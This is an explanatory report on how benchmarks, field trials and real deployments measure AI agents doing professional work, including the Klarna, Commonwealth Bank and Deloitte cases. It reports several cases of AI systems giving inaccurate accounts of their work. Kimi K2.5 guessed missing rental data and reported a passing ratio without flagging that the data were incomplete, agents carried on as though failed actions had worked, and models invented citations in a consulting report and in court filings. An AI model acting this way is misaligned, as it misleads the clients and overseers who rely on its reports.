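Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also overestimate how often an agent completes the whole job. Testers often give the agent correct inputs for the step they are measuring, but in a real job a later step starts from the agent's own earlier output, which may contain errors. An employer should therefore measure how often the agent completes the whole job, and use the figures for individual steps only to find where it goes wrong.

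### Problems that nobody has stated

Test writers have to decide what the problem is before they can mark the answer, but clients often ask for work before they have decided this. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 94 tasks that seven companies needed AI agents to do. One company, which handled data from clinical trials, first asked for an agent to convert Word documents into a structured data format. An agent that did this would have solved the wrong problem, because it turned out in meetings that the company needed one that could work out the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to the fields of a form and check the constraints.

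A test of consistency can miss an omission that a system makes every time. In Surge AI's tax case, Anna needed to hear about a deadline for selling her flat, which she hadn't asked about. Surge AI ran the case five times with each of two models. OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline every time, and Anthropic's Opus included it every time. Astra did answer the question Anna asked, so a practice that tested only for that answer would have concluded after five runs that Astra was completely reliable.

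Testers can find intermittent errors by repeating a task, but they will miss an error that the agent makes every time unless they know what to look for. Such errors also occur outside tax. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, there was one type of task where 11 of 13 agents never got the same task right on all three attempts.

Opus 5.5 can also be unreliable. In another of Surge AI's cases, it told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that unverified assumption. The benchmark's 50 assignments have a median of 30 files each, and the important fact is often in a file that the client has not mentioned. One client, which services industrial silos, believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, any of which might try to tax it.

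The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of a long list of criteria. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, who have more reason to buy it if their models fail. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on a simple return.

### When software fails quietly

Most benchmarks give an agent software that works. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Their benchmark has 382 tasks from 100 kinds of work, including expense auditing and customs processing, and an AI model plays the part of the software by producing its responses. The researchers ran nine leading models of early 2026 under three conditions:

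| Condition | Average completion rate |
|---|---|
| Software works normally | 67.5% |
| Software sometimes returns a visible error, such as a timeout | 62.6% |
| Software sometimes returns incomplete data without an error | 53.4% |

Visible errors did limited damage because an agent can try again. In a task about a bus timetable, Claude Opus 4.6 retried after each of four errors and completed the task. Kimi K2.5 stopped after one error, with three of the four required actions undone.

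Missing data are more dangerous because nothing prompts the agent to retry. In one task, the owner of a block of 15 rental flats had to show that income was at least 1.20 times the loan payments, but the software returned records for only two flats. Claude Opus 4.6 requested the records again, received all 15 and calculated a ratio of 1.19, so the property failed. Kimi K2.5 also tried again, but the fault had not yet cleared. It then treated the other 13 flats as similar to the first two and reported a ratio of 1.72, well above the minimum. The timing of its second request was unlucky, but Kimi could still have reported that the data were incomplete instead of guessing.

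The same could happen in our accountant's month. If a bank's data feed drops a page of transactions and the ledger takes its entries from that feed, the two will match even though both are missing those transactions.

The absolute scores in OCCUBENCH are uncertain because a model simulates the software. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the simulator, average completion across eight agents fell to 29.3%, partly because GPT-5.2 invented hospital rooms and refund rules that weren't in the task. The comparison between the three conditions is more trustworthy because all three used the usual simulator. Evidence also comes from newer models and real test databases. Li and colleagues classified 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. In such failures, agents sometimes carried on as though the action had worked.

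### Practising for the test

A score also overstates what a system can do elsewhere if the model's training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can cause it unintentionally, because they train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. This is why Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions.

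Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble those in the test. This is legitimate and often makes the model better at that kind of work, but it makes the score less informative about other work. Li and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, in the same simulated environment as their benchmark, rewarding it when its actions passed the checks. Its average success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, which put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A shop that wants to automate refunds might well prefer the trained model, but a law firm couldn't infer from these scores that it is better than Astra at any legal work.

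Mistakes in a test can reveal contamination. Reviewers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that scored close to 100% on the original tasks would have had to match some of the wrong answers in the key, which it could hardly do unless it had already learned them.

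A buyer usually can't work out how much of a particular score comes from practice, because developers rarely publish their training data in enough detail. Even GPT-6 Sol's 26-point drop on Mercor's rewritten web-search questions is only a rough indication. The simplest protection is to test the system on work that has never been on the internet, which most firms have plenty of in their own files.

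### What a delegated job costs

How much reliability a firm needs depends on what the errors cost. The earlier calculation for a reconciliation counted the time spent on checking and repairs, but it left out errors that nobody catches. For a job that a person can do for H dollars, the expected cost of giving it to an AI is

A + C + (1 − q)H + uL

where A is the cost of the AI run, C the cost of checking the result, q the share of results that the checker accepts, u the share of jobs in which an error gets past the checker, and L the loss from such an error. The third term assumes that a person redoes every rejected job from the beginning.

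Suppose that an accountant does a job for $400. An AI run costs $5, a review costs $100, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the results, with the accountant redoing the rest. If no errors go undetected, the job costs $185 on average, less than half the accountant's price. Now suppose that 2% of the jobs finished this way contain an undetected error that costs $20,000, and that the accountant makes such an error in 1% of jobs.

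| Cost per job | AI with review | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $5 | $400 |
| Review | $100 | – |
| Redoing rejected work | $80 | – |
| Undetected errors | $400 | $200 |
| Total | $585 | $600 |

The saving has shrunk from $215 to $15. Vendors like to advertise the cost of the AI run, but the total would fall by less than 1% if the run were free.

The result depends on the accountant's own error rate. The two options cost the same if that rate is 0.925%. If the accountant makes such an error in only 0.5% of jobs, the human option costs $500 and the AI costs more. At 2%, the human option costs $800 and the AI saves more than a quarter of that. Sceptics who count only the AI's errors will reject some systems that would have done less harm than the staff they replaced.

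Firms seldom measure how often their professionals make serious errors, and benchmark studies don't provide a usable estimate. The accountants' 37% average in Mercor's trial depends too much on the test conditions to be useful here. A practice could get a better estimate by asking a second accountant to redo a random sample of last year's jobs without seeing the original results.

The review deserves as much attention as the model. Doubling the spending on review to $200 would save $100 per job if it halved the rate of undetected errors to 1%, bringing the cost of the AI option down to $485. Dropping the review would save $180 in checking and redone work, but it would lower the total cost only if the rate of serious errors stayed below 2.9%, which is unlikely when the reviewer has been rejecting one result in five.

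Averages matter less to a small practice than to a large one. The AI is slightly cheaper on average, but in a year with 50 such jobs, a small practice has a 64% chance of at least one $20,000 loss with the AI and a 39% chance with the accountant. A large firm can absorb such losses, but a sole practitioner may reasonably pay $15 more per job to reduce that risk.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that the reliability a firm requires should depend on how independently the agent works. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if somebody reads its work before it has any effect, but it would be unacceptable if its output went straight to clients.

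### How many trials are enough?

A firm can test a system on jobs the firm has already completed. The accounting practice might give the agent the material its accountant originally received for last year's reconciliations, including the ones with missing invoices. It could run some of the jobs several times to see whether the results vary. It could also reword the instructions and delete a page from a bank statement to see how the agent handles the problems described above.

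The rate of undetected errors is the hardest thing to measure. If the trial uses the same quick review as the daily work, the same kinds of errors will go undetected. Somebody therefore has to check the trial results more thoroughly, perhaps by redoing the jobs from the beginning.

Even a trial with no failures leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent jobs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a failure rate of roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 jobs without a failure, a firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To rule out the 2% rate in the example above, it would need about 150 flawless jobs. A vendor's demonstration of ten flawless jobs is consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in four.

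The jobs must also differ from one another and be typical of future work. Running one reconciliation 300 times shows how consistently the agent handles that reconciliation, but gives almost no evidence of how it will handle the next client's work. If checking a job takes as much work as doing it, at $400 a job, checking 300 costs $120,000, so a small practice will probably have to accept more uncertainty or keep a person reviewing the agent's output.

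In many firms the practical choice lies between these two extremes, with the agent finishing some jobs alone and passing others to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for deciding where to draw the line, which they call READY. The team, mostly from Scale AI, tried it on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It works as follows:

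1. The agent answers each question and states how confident it is.
2. On half of the cases, the researchers look for the confidence threshold that meets a target for accuracy with the least human review. Answers below the threshold go to a clinician.
3. They fix the threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. The system qualifies only if the lower bound of a 95% confidence estimate on those new cases still meets the target.

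GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to pass 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to pass only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted when it was wrong. The reported results imply that it was right on about 84% of the cases it kept, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. An employer who pays for the reviews would spend about a quarter less on them with Sonnet 5, even though it scored slightly lower on its own.

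The fourth step ruled out GLM-5.2, the model that appeared to need the least review, at 10.9% of cases. Its estimated accuracy of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below it.

Chatrath and colleagues did not measure how well clinicians would do on the cases passed to them. They assumed a success rate of 90%, so no arrangement in their study could exceed 90%. This assumption also explains the alarming result that, at a target of 85%, every system had to send more than nine cases in ten to a person. The researchers add a safety margin of five points when they choose the threshold, which raises the 85% target to the assumed limit. The result is therefore weak evidence about the agents. Before using the method, a firm would have to find out how accurate its own reviewers are, a number that is also missing from the cost calculation.

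Any such test applies to one version of a system, so the firm has to repeat at least part of it when the vendor changes the model or the scaffold. An unchanged overall score does not show that the system still performs as well on each task, because an update may improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) criticizes pass^k on these grounds and recommends comparing repeated runs task by task.

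Many vendors apparently don't do this work for buyers. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that updating the underlying model improved their product, 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task, and 25.9% had no explicit criteria for judging the results. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but a buyer who asks for the current version's failure rate may find that nobody has measured it.

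## What do studies of people using AI at work find?

Most benchmarks test AI on its own. In an office, an employee usually decides what to ask, reads the answer and uses some of it, so the result depends on that person as well as the model. Studies of people using AI at work have found large gains, no gain and, in one well-known trial, a loss.

### Programmers who were slower and felt faster

The loss appeared in a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

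Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each job. When it was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models between February and June 2025. They didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

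They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours each on average. The jobs that allowed AI took 19% longer.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these averages, a job that needed 100 minutes by hand took 119 minutes with AI. A programmer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would have estimated that the job needed about 149 minutes by hand, and so that AI had saved 30 minutes when it had added 19.

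The programmers could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI affected the time their work took. An employer who asks staff whether a tool saves time could therefore get a sincere answer that is wrong even about whether the tool speeds them up or slows them down.

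Becker and colleagues looked for the cause of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and surveys. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reading the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and it slowed the programmers more on the tasks they knew best. An accountant who has kept a client's books for ten years may have the same problem, because explaining the client to an agent can take longer than doing the work.

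The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the extra time taken runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been slight. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, although those with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could well save a lot of time.

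The accounting practice could copy the design by listing its reconciliations, tossing a coin to decide whether staff can use AI on each one, and recording the time until a partner accepts the result. But it would need many jobs. METR's 246 jobs gave a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. If the practice's jobs varied as much, 40 jobs would give a margin of roughly 45 points, so the practice could detect only a very large effect. Comparing jobs for the same client would narrow the margin.

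### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In its February report on more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the measurements alone don't establish that AI saved time.

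METR thinks AI saved more time than the trial measured, because the trial lost the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most. More programmers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

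Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each, saving 27% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

The trial had other problems. One participant didn't finish any of the jobs they had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a job had taken.

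METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models bring "material acceleration", while the February report calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The February description fits the numbers better, although METR's conversations with participants also point to a real time saving. In either case, the 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025 and does not describe the tools that programmers use now, so it is poor evidence against a product sold in December 2026.

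The finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up is harder to dismiss. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Reported gains in the value of the work were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Looking back, participants also put the value of their work in March 2025 at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed people down even though they felt faster. The survey participants may have had easier projects, but their answers can't show whether that or misjudgment explains the difference.

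METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. If knowing about the bias changed their answers, that is another reason to measure time directly.

### More code without more finished software

Other experiments with programmers have found clear gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which those with access to a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for the less experienced. It also cites a laboratory experiment in which an assistant raised productivity by 56% on the single task of building a simple web server.

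Becker and colleagues doubt that either kind of result shows how AI affects a firm's output. Building a basic web server is unlike most programming work, and the models' training data probably included many examples. When studies count completed tasks in ordinary work, developers can raise the count by splitting a big task into several small ones. METR avoided this by having programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

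Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work further, from writing code to the finished product. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in output at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. They distinguished assistants, which suggest code as a person types, from agents.

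| Measure of code output | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents were statistically significant, but the only significant effect of assistants was the rise in saved changes. Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the software tasks that firms completed and put into use, and the whole features or projects they completed. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

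The delay was in code review, where another engineer reads a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If a feature takes ten hours to write, four to review and six for everything else, writing the code 30% faster saves 2.3 hours. But if the review then takes six hours instead of four, the total falls only from 20 hours to 19.7.

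This is probably the most useful finding for an employer outside software, because most professional firms also have senior people who check junior people's work. If our accounting practice gave every junior an agent, drafts would pile up waiting for review by the partner who signs the accounts, and a benchmark that times only the drafting would not include that delay.

The study is observational, so it depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. A firm that buys agents because it has a backlog would violate that assumption. The result is also consistent with a 10% rise in finished software, which would be worth a great deal to most firms. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, and for agents they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise and is consistent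 with a fall of up to 13.8%.

### Customer support and the novice's advantage

The best-known study of AI in office work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. During their text chats with customers, a tool built on a model from the GPT-3 family suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually in 2020 and 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

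With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who had the tool did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not.

The researchers think the tool learned from past chats what the best workers say and passed this on to the newest workers. That fits the METR trial, where people who already knew the answer had little use for a suggestion. It also means the company's experts supplied much of what made the tool useful. A firm that replaced them with novices using the tool might do well for a while, but the tool would have fewer good examples to learn from when the firm's products changed.

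The model is very old, so the 15% doesn't show how much a current one would add. The study also measured AI as an aid, with a person choosing every reply, so it is weak support for a vendor that wants to remove the person. Nor does it show whether a junior at an accounting practice could use AI to advise a client on salary and tax. A support worker finds out within minutes whether a reply has solved the customer's problem, but bad tax advice may take years to be discovered.

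### Good diagnoses that didn't reach the patient

In medicine, researchers have measured how much of a model's ability is lost when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public, run by a team led from the University of Oxford. Participants read a description of a medical problem and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

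Given the case descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

In the conversations, users often left out symptoms that mattered. The models sometimes suggested the right condition among several wrong ones, and users couldn't tell which to believe. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

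Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these results well. When Bean and colleagues had another model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people. Workplace benchmarks may have the same problem, because many of them use a model to play the customer or colleague, and a simulated client may be more forthcoming than a real one.

Doctors are better than laypeople at describing a case, but they don't necessarily make better diagnoses when they use AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had carefully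 written, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But the researchers had already selected the relevant facts and written them down, which is the physician's job in a clinic, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace the physician.

A larger study in real clinics had a better result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool in 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health runs the clinics, and the tool used GPT-4o from OpenAI, which took part in the study. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a warning if something looked wrong. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study found no significant difference in how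 patients said they felt afterwards.

GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford trial, so the model alone can't explain the different results. The Kenyan clinicians knew more about medicine than the British public, and they didn't have to think of the right question, because the tool checked their notes automatically. Penda also coached them to act on the warnings. Buying a model doesn't provide expert staff, automatic checks or coaching, and a vendor's benchmark score can't show whether a buyer has them.

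Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may well ask patients better questions. Only another trial with real people can show whether ordinary users now get most of the benefit, since the 2024 models already had excellent scores when tested without users.

### Freelance work

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for changes in demand, because clients there can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a study of these changes based on Upwork's records. They reported that demand was shifting between services and that clients were combining skills in new ways.

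*Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that AI-related postings with a fixed price had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same kind of work and the same month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts that led to paid work, the AI-related ones involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, the higher rate and extra hours come to about 43% more money, so most of the extra budget probably pays for bigger projects. This is only a rough check, because the fixed-price and hourly figures come from different contracts.

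These are associations in data up to April 2026. Clients with large projects may be more likely to mention AI. Some freelancers may also benefit from AI-related work while others lose simple jobs that clients now do themselves, and a comparison of the remaining postings can't measure the jobs that clients never posted.

OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so both have an interest in the finding that AI enlarges freelance work. They are also business partners. Yeung (2026) reports in *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* that they announced joint training and certification for freelancers in December 2025, and that Upwork became available inside ChatGPT in April 2026. An outside team should repeat the analysis, though these ties are no reason to reject the figures.

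Another study of Upwork, which followed nearly 50,000 freelancers from the start of 2021 to early 2026, had a worse result for skilled workers. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, skilled freelancers and less experienced ones using AI now seem more interchangeable to clients. That would fit the customer support study, where the tool narrowed the gap between novices and experts. But clients choose a freelancer before seeing the work, so their choices reflect what they expect from a novice with AI, and those expectations may be wrong.

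### Employment records

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll data from 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment grew even in the most exposed occupations, by 1.1% a year. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had already found a fall among young workers in exposed occupations, which remained after allowing for changes in interest rates and remote work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were doing the young workers' jobs, the falls should be larger at firms that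 encourage its use, unless staff elsewhere use it just as much. These records alone don't show that AI does the work well, because payrolls record whom a firm employs and not the quality of its work. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, because money is tight or because remote work has made juniors harder to train. It may also replace them with AI and get worse work. Steady employment doesn't show that AI does the work badly either, since a firm whose staff become more productive may take on more clients.

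### Are field studies out of date when they appear?

A vendor can reasonably object that every study here tested an older product than the one on sale. Researchers need months to recruit people, watch them work and analyse the results, while developers release new models every few weeks. The support tool dates from 2020, and the Oxford trial used models from 2024. METR published its first trial in July 2025. When it reported its second seven months later, the estimate for the returning programmers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

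METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how fast the effect changes. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months apart, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear goal and a result that a computer can measure, which suits AI very well, so few accountants should expect as large a gain from a new model. But the pilot shows that a figure for time saved can be badly out of date within half a year.

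The objection therefore holds for the size of a gain, and sometimes for its direction. It is weaker where the cause lies with people or with how a firm organises its work. Two of the causes that Becker and colleagues found for the slowdown, unreliable output and the difficulty of working in a very large project, should diminish as models improve. But a better model still won't have access to what a client told a partner over lunch unless somebody records it, and it won't make staff better at judging how much time they have saved.

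Code review falls somewhere between the two. Better agents should make fewer mistakes per change, but they produce more changes, so reviewers' total work could rise or fall.

Researchers can rerun benchmarks within days of an AI release, but benchmarks mostly leave out the user, the reviewer and the time both spend. Faster field experiments would help, and METR is considering short, intensive ones with higher pay. These experiments may have to compare one AI with another, as the November pilot did, because fewer people will agree to work without AI. Such a comparison could help our accounting practice choose between two products, but it couldn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

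## What happened when organisations handed professional work to AI?

The clearest successes so far are in software. In May 2026, one engineer supervised a team of AI agents that translated more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. Some of the clearest failures are in customer service, consulting and law, where organisations cut jobs or sent out documents before anyone had properly checked the AI's work. None of these cases had a comparison group, but there are good records for several of what went right or wrong.

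### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its customer service assistant, which uses OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), the assistant handled two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and the company expected it to improve profit by $40 million.

The 700 figure measures workload. Klarna had also laid off 700 people in 2022, but its press office told Shibu, a reporter for *Entrepreneur*, that the layoffs were unrelated to the assistant. Journalists still confuse the two numbers. For example, Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers"), writes that Klarna introduced AI and dismissed hundreds of staff.

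Klarna's assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Divided among 700 agents, that is about 3,300 each, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. A person could keep up that pace by holding several text chats at once, but it suggests that the assistant was mostly answering short, simple questions. If so, the third of chats left for people may have involved much more than a third of the work.

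Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company's workforce had shrunk by about 40% (新浪网, *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%*, 2026). He attributed this to investment in AI and to a hiring freeze during which Klarna didn't replace people who left. In December 2023, two months before Klarna published the assistant's first results, he had announced that the company was hiring only engineers.

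By May 2025, customer feedback showed that service had suffered, according to Value the Markets' *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*. Klarna began recruiting people again, on flexible, gig-style contracts, and Siemiatkowski said that human agents would provide a "VIP" service. The retreat was limited, because AI still handled about two thirds of enquiries. By early 2026, Sacra reports, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. Klarna has since extended AI to other services, including a personal assistant that finds products and buys them for customers, announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

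### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the union representing its staff that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of the jobs were on a customer enquiry line where the bank had introduced an AI voice bot. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

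Even that forecast would hardly have justified the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each, so each call would have to take more than 50 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. Either the bank was counting on further savings or it had badly overestimated how many people the bot would free.

Calls then rose, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union is a party to the dispute, but *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that, after the case went to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank accepted that workloads had increased and the jobs were not redundant. It apologised in August and let the 45 workers choose between staying and taking a payout. The bank also told Information Age, an Australian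 technology publication, that its original decision had been incorrect.

The bot may have answered thousands of calls while demand grew for some other reason, so the rise in calls doesn't prove that it was useless. But the bank was wrong to declare the jobs redundant before it had reliable evidence that the work had gone.

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank's apology is consistent with either her explanation or a forecasting error.

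### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Australia won a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the government's system for penalising welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte used generative AI to help produce its final report, which it delivered in July 2025.

An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist passed on the academic's concerns and that a deputy secretary asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. On 27 August the department forwarded further questions, this time about the court cases the report cited.

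Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte's original report included three non-existent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The department posted a corrected version on the Friday before a long weekend, with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed. According to a note in the corrected version, quoted by Willison (2025), Deloitte had updated the report on 26 September to correct its citations and reference list.

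Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter of 14 October. It refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the original contract value. The firm still plans to invest $3 billion in generative AI by the 2030 financial year, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

People at Deloitte were still responsible for this report, so the case is closer to AI assisting professionals than replacing them. Having people responsible for a report does little to protect the client if nobody looks up the references. False references don't prove that the findings are wrong, but they give the client good reason to doubt that the rest of the report was checked.

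### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have had the same problem for longer. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content, usually citations of cases that do not exist. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, in which a lawyer had relied on ChatGPT.

The list had 712 cases in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) records 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026. The total was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill.

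The database therefore grew at a fairly steady rate of about five cases a day in both parts of 2026, although its total tripled in under ten months. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and wider publicity probably makes judges and opponents more likely to check.

The count is not an error rate for lawyers. It includes people who represent themselves, whom Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, excluded from its study of the lawyers who file such papers. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and the much larger number of filings in which lawyers used AI without incident.

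Specialist software can also have this problem, even though many legal research tools look up real documents and give them to the model before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools gave false or misleading output 17% to 33% of the time. The guide gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, as an example. The study tested older products, but the ruling suggests that the word "legal" in a product's name still doesn't guarantee accurate output.

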